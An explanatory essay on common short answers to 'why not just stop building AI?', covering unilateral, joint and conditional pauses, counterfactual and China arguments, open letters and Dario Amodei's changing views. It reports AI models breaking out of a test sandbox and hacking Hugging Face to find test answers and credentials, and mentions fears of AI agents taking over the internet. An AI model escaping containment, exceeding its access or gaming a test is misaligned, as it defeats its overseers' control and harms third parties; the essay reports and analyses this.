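# Short answers to "why not just stop building AI?": consistency, honesty and predicting the audience

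## The question and who gets asked it

Anyone who says that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic is soon asked the obvious question, "Why not just stop building it?" Executives hear it from interviewers, researchers from friends, and campaigners and legislators from the public. In July 2025 the podcaster Theo Von asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether there should be "kind of like a slowing things down" (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026 an arts journalist asked a colleague on the technology beat about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", as Forlini (2026) recounts in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. People usually have to answer such questions briefly, and a listener who finds the answer poor may decide that the speaker is confused or insincere.

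The answers use some technical terms. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. If a model steals the answers to a test its developers wanted it to solve, that is a small failure of alignment. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, such as a single system that outperforms the best human experts in physics, law and military planning.

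These distinctions matter because the "it" in "stop building it" is vague. Someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better AI tools for medicine, as several public figures do in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), explicitly left most AI development alone and concerned only the training of the largest models. If a listener imagines switching off ChatGPT while the speaker means stopping the next training run, they are discussing different proposals.

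### Three questions in one

The question also leaves open who would do the stopping. It can mean "why don't you stop?", "why doesn't everyone stop?" or "why doesn't the government stop it?", and a good answer to one may not answer another.

"Why don't you stop?" is about the speaker's own conduct, and so about a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops whatever the others do. OpenAI made a limited pause in the summer of 2026, halting parts of its frontier development after its models had broken into another company's systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). To answer the question, a speaker has to explain what would change in the world if their company stopped, and why they still work there. Altman told Von that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. This is a form of the counterfactual argument, which holds that stopping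 is useless or harmful because others would build the same thing anyway.

"Why doesn't everyone stop?" is a question about coordination. It concerns a joint pause, which is a halt or slowdown that all leading developers or states adopt together. The Future of Life Institute's letter proposed a pause of at least six months covering "all key actors". *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on the website of the research group GovAI, describes a more elaborate scheme in which a developer halts certain work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and halt related work of their own, and they all resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

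The reference site AISafety.info gives a short answer to this reading in *Why don't we just not build AGI if it's so dangerous?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most human work). Avoiding the danger requires that nobody ever builds an unaligned system, but each company worries that a less careful rival will overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better by holding back together, yet each party gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do. A fuller answer would have to explain how rivals could check on one another and address antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

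In a conditional pause, one party stops first and resumes if others do not follow within a stated time. For example, a company might stop training new models for three months and announce that it will resume unless its main rivals have stopped by then. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would instead gather commitments before anyone stops. Employees would promise to stop working on more capable models for some months, but the promise would take effect only once a set number of people at every frontier company had signed it.

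"Why doesn't the government stop it?" is about law and politics. The speaker has to say which government, what it would forbid and what would happen elsewhere. PauseAI, a campaign group, concedes that if one country stops, others will continue, and that the first AGI might then come from a developer unwilling to cooperate. Governments have intervened in some cases, though. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both measures restricted access to finished models, a much smaller step than halting training.

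Thirty seconds of speech is about 75 words, which is enough for only one of these answers, so speakers can choose the reading of the question that is easiest for them. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. A day later Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the two positions as rival approaches, and as policy they are. But neither position explains why OpenAI or Anthropic does not stop.

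Legislators can also redirect the question to others. In early September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on AI companies to work together to remove the risk of a catastrophe, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). About five weeks earlier, more than a thousand employees of those companies had asked the US government for help with the same problem.

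### From the pause letter to the Coxon resignation

Since 2023, much of the public argument about stopping AI development has taken place in open letters. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its pause letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Within days, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine for shutting everything down.

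On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, said in a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. The statement includes no request that anyone stop or slow down.

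The Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). AISafety.info compares the three texts in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Leaders of all the major AI companies backed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which called for no restrictions. Of the company leaders, only Elon Musk had signed the pause letter, and none had signed the superintelligence statement at its launch. Members of the public who know this record have good reason to ask "why don't you stop?" and to mean it personally.

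In July 2026 OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test, and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own on 21 July.

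OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, said the models had pursued the goal OpenAI set them by a route nobody expected (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*). So the incident is much better evidence that a leading company can lose control of a test than that models have developed goals of their own. It mattered to the public argument that the harm was real and the victim was another company.

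On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison later wrote on his blog that it had 1,324 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and their companies both endorsed it. It is about 160 words long, or roughly a minute of speech. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, so signing it did not mean asking for a slowdown now.

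Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, welcomed the letter and defended its vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, called it "softpedaling" and said that if experts disagreed this way about the safety of a bridge, the bridge would be closed immediately. The public comments show how wide a range of views the wording had to cover. In the copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, Micah Carroll of OpenAI writes that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet.

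Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was another signatory. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned with a post on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His complaint, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was that their safety work is inadequate for the pressure it is under; he did not accuse them of faking it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic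 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports far fewer views for similar posts, with 6.1 million for the safety researcher Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024 and about one million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had improved and credits the timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres during 2026. He adds that opinions also spread because people see others holding them. If he is right, the size of the audience doesn't show how sound Coxon's warning was, but it does mean that millions of people with no background in the subject met the question at once.

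### What listeners suspect

Many people suspect company leaders and staff of selling something. Critics say that frightening claims about a product raise the company's valuation and invite rules that only large incumbents can meet. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people read Hubinger's reply as either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The computer scientist Cal Newport treated it as a threat in the essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. The 10% figure is part of the trouble because outsiders may hear it differently from people inside a lab, where it can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. Axios likens its effect on outsiders to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of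 ending in catastrophe.

Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the employees' letter, believes that the signatories he knows are sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suspects that talk of ulterior motives comes partly from fear, because sincere warnings would be disturbing. He may be right, but this guess does little to reassure someone concerned about an employee's stock. Coxon had a better reply. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. The complaint then changed. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Forlini, who was more sympathetic, objected that he had named no project to shut down and no law to pass.

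Safety researchers outside the AI companies have no share price to protect, but people may doubt that they have taken their own claim seriously. Katja Grace caricatured the field's old reflex in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In her caricature, people who thought they might build a machine able to remake the world dismissed the idea of coordinating to stop one as delusional. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, but she objected that colleagues said "of course not" and then avoided thinking about it.

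Some people suspect campaigners for a halt of being naive about China, and others suspect them of wanting a world government. Mowshowitz complains about opponents who cry "international tyranny" at any groundwork for a deal. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed the employees' letter, shares the worry and warns that many pause proposals put control of AI in a few hands. Campaigners can also add to the suspicion by softening what they ask for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, says in Hardin's announcement that it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the statement contains the word "prohibition", so a listener could reasonably understand it as a ban.

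Legislators who want to act risk looking panicked or ineffectual. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty applies only to events outside "structured testing", and the break-in began in a test. Legislators who would go further and halt development at home have to answer the charge that they are handing the lead to China.

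## Which short answers hold together

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people at AI companies would build something they think could destroy the world. The puzzle comes from three statements that many of those people seem to accept:

1. This technology may kill everyone.
2. One should not build what may kill everyone.
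3. We are building it, or helping those who do.

Someone can consistently accept all three statements by admitting to doing wrong. But almost everyone also says the work is justified, which creates a contradiction. They then have to drop or qualify one of the statements, and the common short answers differ mainly in which one they drop or qualify.

People who agree on the word "may" can still disagree widely about how likely extinction is. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, accepts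 there is a risk but sees no realistic path to extinction for at least three years. The second statement is much easier to accept if the chance is 50% than if it is one in a million, so without a figure, listeners have to guess how good a justification to expect.

### Five answers and what they assume

The most direct answer is "we should stop now, alone if necessary, and tell everyone else to stop too". People who give this answer accept the first two statements and want to make the third false. Alexander, who opposes the position, named it SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, treats stopping as the obvious default for anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone, and puts the burden of proof on those who continue.

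There are two ways to defend "alone if need be". Some people believe there is a duty to stop because building such a thing is wrong whatever others do, just as murder is wrong even if another murderer is waiting. They don't need forecasts about rivals, but they have to accept stopping even where it makes catastrophe more likely. Others predict that one company's exit would lower the total risk because rivals would slow down or governments would take notice, but they may be wrong about how rivals would behave.

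*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause, during which the company would move its staff to alignment and product work. This position assumes less, since its defenders only have to believe that rivals might follow and that finding out is worth losing a few months of lead.

A second answer is "we would stop if the others did, and we are trying to bring that about". This qualifies the second statement by placing the duty not to build on all developers together. Luise Freese (2026) argues in *Competition Is Not an Excuse* that if companies that hold back lose out to companies that don't, that is the textbook reason to bind them all with common rules. The unstated premises are that rivals can check on one another, that an agreement would last long enough to matter, and that the speaker is really working for one. Listeners can test the last premise by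 asking a company to publish the terms on which it would stop.

Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than hardware. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape an agreement to stop can produce more capable AI, so the agreement may weaken over time. Carlsmith also separates halting progress ("red-lighting") from approving the next step once it is safe ("green-lighting"). Someone who wants to "stop until it is safe" is asking for both, and green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries because inspectors might need to see one another's secrets.

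Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disputes that developers face a coordination problem in a comment on Nate Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). He argues that extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, so no lab can push the harm onto others as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Drawing on a model by the economist Chad Jones, he concludes that labs continue because they estimate the risks and benefits differently. If he is right, "we would stop if the others did" is untrue of many developers, who continue because they think the benefits justify the risks.

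But Barnett understates the gap between private and public interests. A founder who takes the gamble risks their own life for a chance at a fortune and a place in history. Most other people run the same risk for a smaller share of the gain, so they could reasonably reject odds that the founder accepts.

Anyone who wants to stop, alone or with others, also has to assume that people will use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) expresses this in a model that separates the danger of advancing to new capabilities, which ends during a pause, from the danger of living with existing systems, which continues. Suppose this second danger starts at w a month and safety research reduces it at a rate m. A pause of δ months then adds a danger of w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m. If m is 0.1, a 12-month pause adds as much danger as seven months at the starting level, and it is worthwhile if the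 knowledge gained lowers the later risk by more than that. If m is zero, the pause adds a danger of δw and does not lower the later risk.

People who call for a stop should be able to say who will do the safety research in the meantime, and on which AI systems. But the model leaves out other changes that could happen during a pause. Katja Grace's 2022 essay for AI Impacts mentions shifts in public opinion and in relations between countries, either of which could make a longer pause possible.

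The third answer is "we can't stop this, so the best we can do is steer it". Its defenders qualify the second statement differently. They say one may build the dangerous thing if others would otherwise build a more dangerous version. Decker makes an economic argument for this in a post that Mechanize sponsored, though he says his views are independent. He argues that precautions take time and money that only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This argument depends on the leading company being more careful than its rivals and eventually using its lead to improve safety rather than to stay ahead.

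Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, attacks the first of these assumptions in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that in many human conflicts both sides have equally good reason to think they are right, and either side can adopt a plan that depends on "we are the good guys". If each leading developer believes it is the most careful, they will all race, and all but one will be mistaken. A company's opinion of its own carefulness is therefore weak evidence, and listeners should ask what outsiders have found.

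Steering is compatible with working for a joint pause, because people can lobby for an agreement and do alignment research in case it fails. Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it debated how to divide effort between the two, exchanging statements in private and revising them until neither wanted to change anything more. They report in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that their positions ended up much closer.

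People who give the fourth answer reject the second statement. They say the benefits of advanced AI are worth the risk, or that enforcing a halt would do more harm than the risk. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive will die anyway.

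The argument that AI's benefits justify pressing on holds only if the risk of extinction is small, if more time would hardly reduce it, or if a short delay would turn into a very long one. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of research would cut it to 9% should accept the delay, even counting only people alive today.

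The argument from enforcement has a hidden premise too. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause and the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection is plausible if people can train dangerous models on ordinary computers. As long as training needs huge data centres, inspectors could watch a limited number of buildings and chip factories. But Carlsmith's point about algorithms supports Hodak, because a long ban would have to cover smaller and smaller facilities. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power.

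The last answer is "the risk isn't real, so there is nothing to stop". People who give it are consistent, because they reject the first statement. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, thinks people should worry about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, and about a few companies using fear to shut everyone else out of the technology. This assumes that superintelligence is far off, or that people will be able to control it. A warning can be both profitable and true, so suspicion of the companies' motives can't establish either assumption.

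The survey that Alexander cites also counts against the idea that only companies with something to sell are worried, because most of the researchers surveyed had no company affiliation. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because nobody has experience of superintelligence. Decker's milder claim, that extinction is at least three years away, is a reason to continue for now, but he still needs one of the other answers to justify continuing after that.

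### The counterfactual argument in numbers

The case for steering rests on the counterfactual argument, and a little algebra shows when that argument works. Suppose a careful company has a chance *q* of being the first to build superintelligence. The probability of catastrophe is *g* if the careful company is first and *b* if someone else is. Staying in the race raises the risk by *a*, because competition makes everyone hurry. Leaving publicly would lower the risk by *e*, for example because it might prompt governments to act.

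If the company stays, the total risk is qg + (1 − q)b + a. If it leaves, someone else is certain to be first and the risk is b − e. Staying is safer only if

q(b − g) > a + e.

The left side is the benefit of having a careful company in the race. The right side is the harm from its presence, including the lost chance to raise the alarm. If q = 0.3, b = 0.25 and g = 0.15, the left side is 0.3 × 0.10, or 3 percentage points. If a and e are one point each, the risk is 23% with the company in the race and 24% without it, so it should stay. If they are two points each, the risk is 24% with it and 23% without it, so it should leave.

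These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the five quantities. Varying them shows which beliefs matter most.

| What the speaker believes | q | b | g | Most that a + e can be, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| The company is unlikely to be first | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| The company is likely to be first | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 6.0 |
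| The company is only slightly safer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| The company is far safer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| Alignment is nearly hopeless for anyone | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| The risk is low for everyone | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

To justify staying on these grounds, a speaker has to believe that the company has a serious chance of being first, that it is much safer than its rivals, that its presence hardly speeds up the race, and that a public exit would achieve little. "Someone else would build it anyway" is only a small part of that argument. If the company is no safer than its rivals, the left side is zero and staying cannot lower the risk.

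Some of these beliefs are also hard to hold together. Rivals usually hurry to catch a company that is likely to be first, so a high q tends to come with a high a. A company with a reputation for care would attract more attention by leaving, which raises e. Company leaders who say their example improves the whole industry will find it hard to argue that nobody would notice if they stopped.

The inequality leaves out one benefit of staying. A careful company may publish safety research that makes its rivals' systems safer. Suppose this lowers b by two points. If the research depends on staying in the race, the left side rises from 3 points to 4.4. But if the company could stop training frontier models and still produce the same research, the left side falls to 2.4 points, because rivals' systems would be safer whether or not it stayed. So the case for staying depends a good deal on whether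 useful safety research requires access to the newest models.

Grace's essay for AI Impacts includes a similar model. In one example, an unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent is racing as fast as it can, and a side that invests fully in safety has no chance of winning. Each side also gets half the benefit of the other's safety work. The best strategy is to put everything into safety and lose the race, even though these conditions seem to favor racing. Grace warns that her models are probably not very good, and uses them only to show that the case for racing is far from obvious.

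The calculation is different for one employee, who barely changes the company's chance of being first. An alignment researcher who lowers g by 0.1 points reduces the total risk by 0.03 points if q is 0.3. A researcher who makes the models more capable raises q a little and probably raises a as well. "I stay because we are the careful ones" is therefore a better answer from the alignment researcher than from the capabilities researcher.

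### Claims that clash

Listeners often notice a contradiction before they work out what the speaker believes. The pairs of answers below sound inconsistent when the same person gives both, but an extra premise reconciles most of them.

| One claim | Another claim | A premise that reconciles them |
|---|---|---|
| "Coordination is impossible." | "We call for coordination." | Coordination is unlikely today, but public pressure or a serious accident could make it possible. |
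| "Alignment is unsolved." | "We will build it safely." | We expect to solve it before the dangerous stage, and we will stop there if we haven't. |
| "We can't pause for even a few months." | "Our lead gives us time to be careful." | The same months are worth more later, when models are close to dangerous. |
| "We should stop alone." | "A pause works only if everyone joins." | Stopping alone makes the others more likely to join. |
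| "Nobody can stop AI." | "Regulation would kill AI in this country." | One government can stop its own companies but not everyone else's. |
| "AI is only a tool." | "Whoever builds it first will dominate the world." | AI will be extremely powerful and will still obey its owners. |
| "A pause would collapse within months." | "A pause would last for ever." | None, if both claims are about the same pause. |

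The premise in the first pair works only if the speaker drops the word "impossible". Someone who means it literally has no reason to call for coordination except to look good. Carlsmith is harsher on people who oppose restraint but admit that humanity could not survive some realistic scenarios without it, writing that for those scenarios "our plan is to die".

The second pair's premise is a promise, which is worth little unless the company says what would count as failure and who would decide. Carlsmith shares the common hope that AI systems will do most of the alignment research themselves, but he notes that even automated researchers need time, so automating the research doesn't remove the need to be able to slow down.

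People who plan to save their lead for later have a respectable argument, which Grace also listed in 2022. Safety research may be more useful when researchers can study more advanced systems, so a company that can pause only once should perhaps do it near the end. But it is hard to know when the end is near. A company in a close race will always have a reason to wait another month, and its leaders will be judging the danger while their rivals catch up.

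The "only a tool" answer assumes that AI will obey its owners, which amounts to assuming that alignment will be easy. Many people believe that, but they should say so, because it is what the other side disputes.

### If one country stops

"If we stop, China will build it" applies the counterfactual argument to countries. The researcher Carl Shulman gives a careful version in the comments on Sharpe's essay. He argues that the closer the race between countries, the less room anyone has for safety work at the critical moment, and that if the United States slows down without an agreement, it narrows the gap and makes a later pause harder. He compares this to favouring treaties that shrink every nuclear arsenal while opposing NATO immediately destroying its own weapons.

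Shulman's objection applies only to a pause by one country. He supports international agreements, and thinks the American and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow the government. Anyone who cites China against a joint pause therefore needs a further premise, such as that China would refuse to sign or would cheat.

Another commenter, Larks, questions even the narrower claim. If one country paused, the other might gain a commanding lead and so have more time to be careful. It might relax and pause too, or slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman finds the first two unlikely. He sees some truth in the third but still expects the gap to close. Larks also suggests asking how good it would be if China credibly paused on its own, and how many of the reasons apply to the United States. An American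 who thinks a Chinese pause would make the world safer can't also hold that a pause by one country always makes it more dangerous.

How long the leader could pause without being overtaken depends on the size of its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader whose nearest follower is six months behind and closes about a tenth of the gap each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. The leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This figure is close to an assumption, because the model is calibrated to a catch-up time of 12 months. Still, it shows that a country with any real lead can stop for a while without losing first place. A speaker who rules out even a three-month pause must believe that the lead is very small or that the country will need it later.

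The kind of race also matters. Grace shows in the AI Impacts essay that whether it is a prisoner's dilemma, as people often assume, depends on how dangerous the technology is. In her simplest game, two players each choose whether to build. A player loses 1 unit by building, and one who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. This is the usual arms race, in which each player does better by building regardless of what the other does. In what she calls the "suicide race", building by either player destroys everything, so neither has a reason to build even if the other does.

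Grace also works through a case in between, where building brings a 50% chance of destruction and each player should do whatever the other does. With the same payoffs, this holds for any chance of destruction between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, building is always the better choice, and above 90%, not building is.

As Grace says, these boundaries depend on invented payoffs, and one of them strongly favors racing. She treats extinction as no worse than losing to the rival, counting each as a loss of 10 units. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead, the lower boundary drops from 45% to about 8%. So someone who gives extinction a 10% chance, and thinks it ten times worse than losing to China, should want to stop if China stops. For that person the obstacle is trust, and "China will never agree because racing is in its interest" is wrong unless Chinese leaders think the risk is much lower. If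 they do, showing them evidence of the danger may achieve more than trying to beat them.

Grace adds that people who make the China objection tend to speak as if only Americans could act. If China is the only reason the United States won't accept limits, then China is in an excellent position to propose them.

### Past restraint and the fear of a permanent pause

Grace's 2022 essay lists counterexamples to the belief that people always build a technology if it is valuable enough, which underlies many versions of "we can't stop". US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, organised their own moratorium and then agreed on rules that prohibited some experiments. Many countries refrain from cloning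 people or editing their genes without any explicit agreement between them, even though a country that went ahead might gain an advantage. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

She also mentions cases where people were simply slow. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from the mould until 1939.

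These cases refute the claim that valuable technologies always arrive as fast as possible. They are weaker evidence that governments could halt frontier AI. No country feared that a rival would gain control of the world by developing a strep vaccine, and nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on cloning. Human gene editing is the most useful comparison because countries with very different politics adopted similar rules. The closest military comparison, biological weapons, is less encouraging because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then ran a large secret programme to make them.

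Sharpe argues against inevitability from similar precedents, though he concedes that the analogies are imperfect. He says that technology results from human choices, and that not building AGI until people are confident in its safety is a coherent option that few discuss. But in May 2025 he thought that pausing all frontier development was neither feasible nor quite warranted. He preferred that countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a global pause. Holly Elmore, a founder of PauseAI, replied that campaigners weaken their position by calling a pause unrealistic, since what is realistic depends partly on what the public says is realistic. She has a point about bargaining, but Sharpe was making a prediction, and a speaker who privately shares his doubts can't honestly tell an audience that a pause would be easy to achieve.

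Some opponents instead fear that a pause would work too well. wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run growth in computing power, and to the recent surge of investment, which depends on momentum and market mood. On this view, a pause would break the momentum and scare off investors, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress, and superintelligence might never be built.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the risk of not restarting AI development for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She adds that the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with that from regulating too little.

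Grace has the stronger argument on "never". If Moore's law continues, a given training run will keep getting cheaper, so restarting will take less investment each year. A permanent pause would need something other than cost to keep AI from returning, such as a lasting taboo or a determined world government.

A pause lasting decades is much easier to imagine, and Grace's examples make it more plausible. The ban on strep vaccine trials lasted about thirty years while the disease killed millions. If we generously assume that safe superintelligence would prevent every death, more than a fifth of the people alive today would die because of a thirty-year delay. Someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably reject a delay that long, even if it removed a 10% risk of extinction, and still support a two-year pause. Someone who also counts future generations would probably accept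 thirty years, since extinction would prevent all of those generations from existing.

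## What AI companies, campaigners and opponents have answered

### Dario Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has answered the question at least five times since 2025, and his answer has changed. In a 2025 interview he said he was not at all an advocate of stopping or pausing the technology, because "it's just not possible". He said that rival countries would carry on, and that proposing even mild limits had already put him up against many trillions of dollars of capital.

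That answer covers whether a pause could happen, but not whether Amodei would want one. Anthropic had a written position on the second question. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company considered the possibility that nobody can control AI much more capable than people. Its role would then be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the problem were slightly less hopeless, the answer might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Anthropic added that it should act as though it might be in such a situation until it had good evidence that it wasn't.

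The interview and the 2023 document are consistent if a halt that is impossible today becomes possible once the danger is obvious. But a listener who hears only "not possible" can't know about that assumption, and the answer makes it harder for Anthropic to raise the alarm later.

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* rejected even a substantial slowdown as "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is too simple. If every company in the democracies slowed down by agreement or by law, he said, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to make them stop.

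By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that outside testers check the largest ones for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He did not ask for a slowdown and warned against getting ahead of the evidence, but he thought a time might come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems would look less like aircraft and more like nuclear material for weapons.

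The June plan's power to block releases would not address a model that is dangerous while still inside the company. That gap became obvious in July, when an unreleased prototype under test was among the models that broke into Hugging Face.

On the weekend of 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He added that this does not mean halting training. Companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

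He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems now do so much of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that a more capable group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage if it was no better aligned. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

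His plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei changed his mind about a slowdown between January and September, and he was open about having become convinced only recently. He did not contradict himself, because he gave up his earlier view. His view of a halt has hardly changed. He called it impossible in a 2025 interview, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called it "both infeasible and undesirable". So anyone who cites the 2025 interview and the September essay as proof of hypocrisy is mostly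 comparing a claim about halting with a claim about slowing down.

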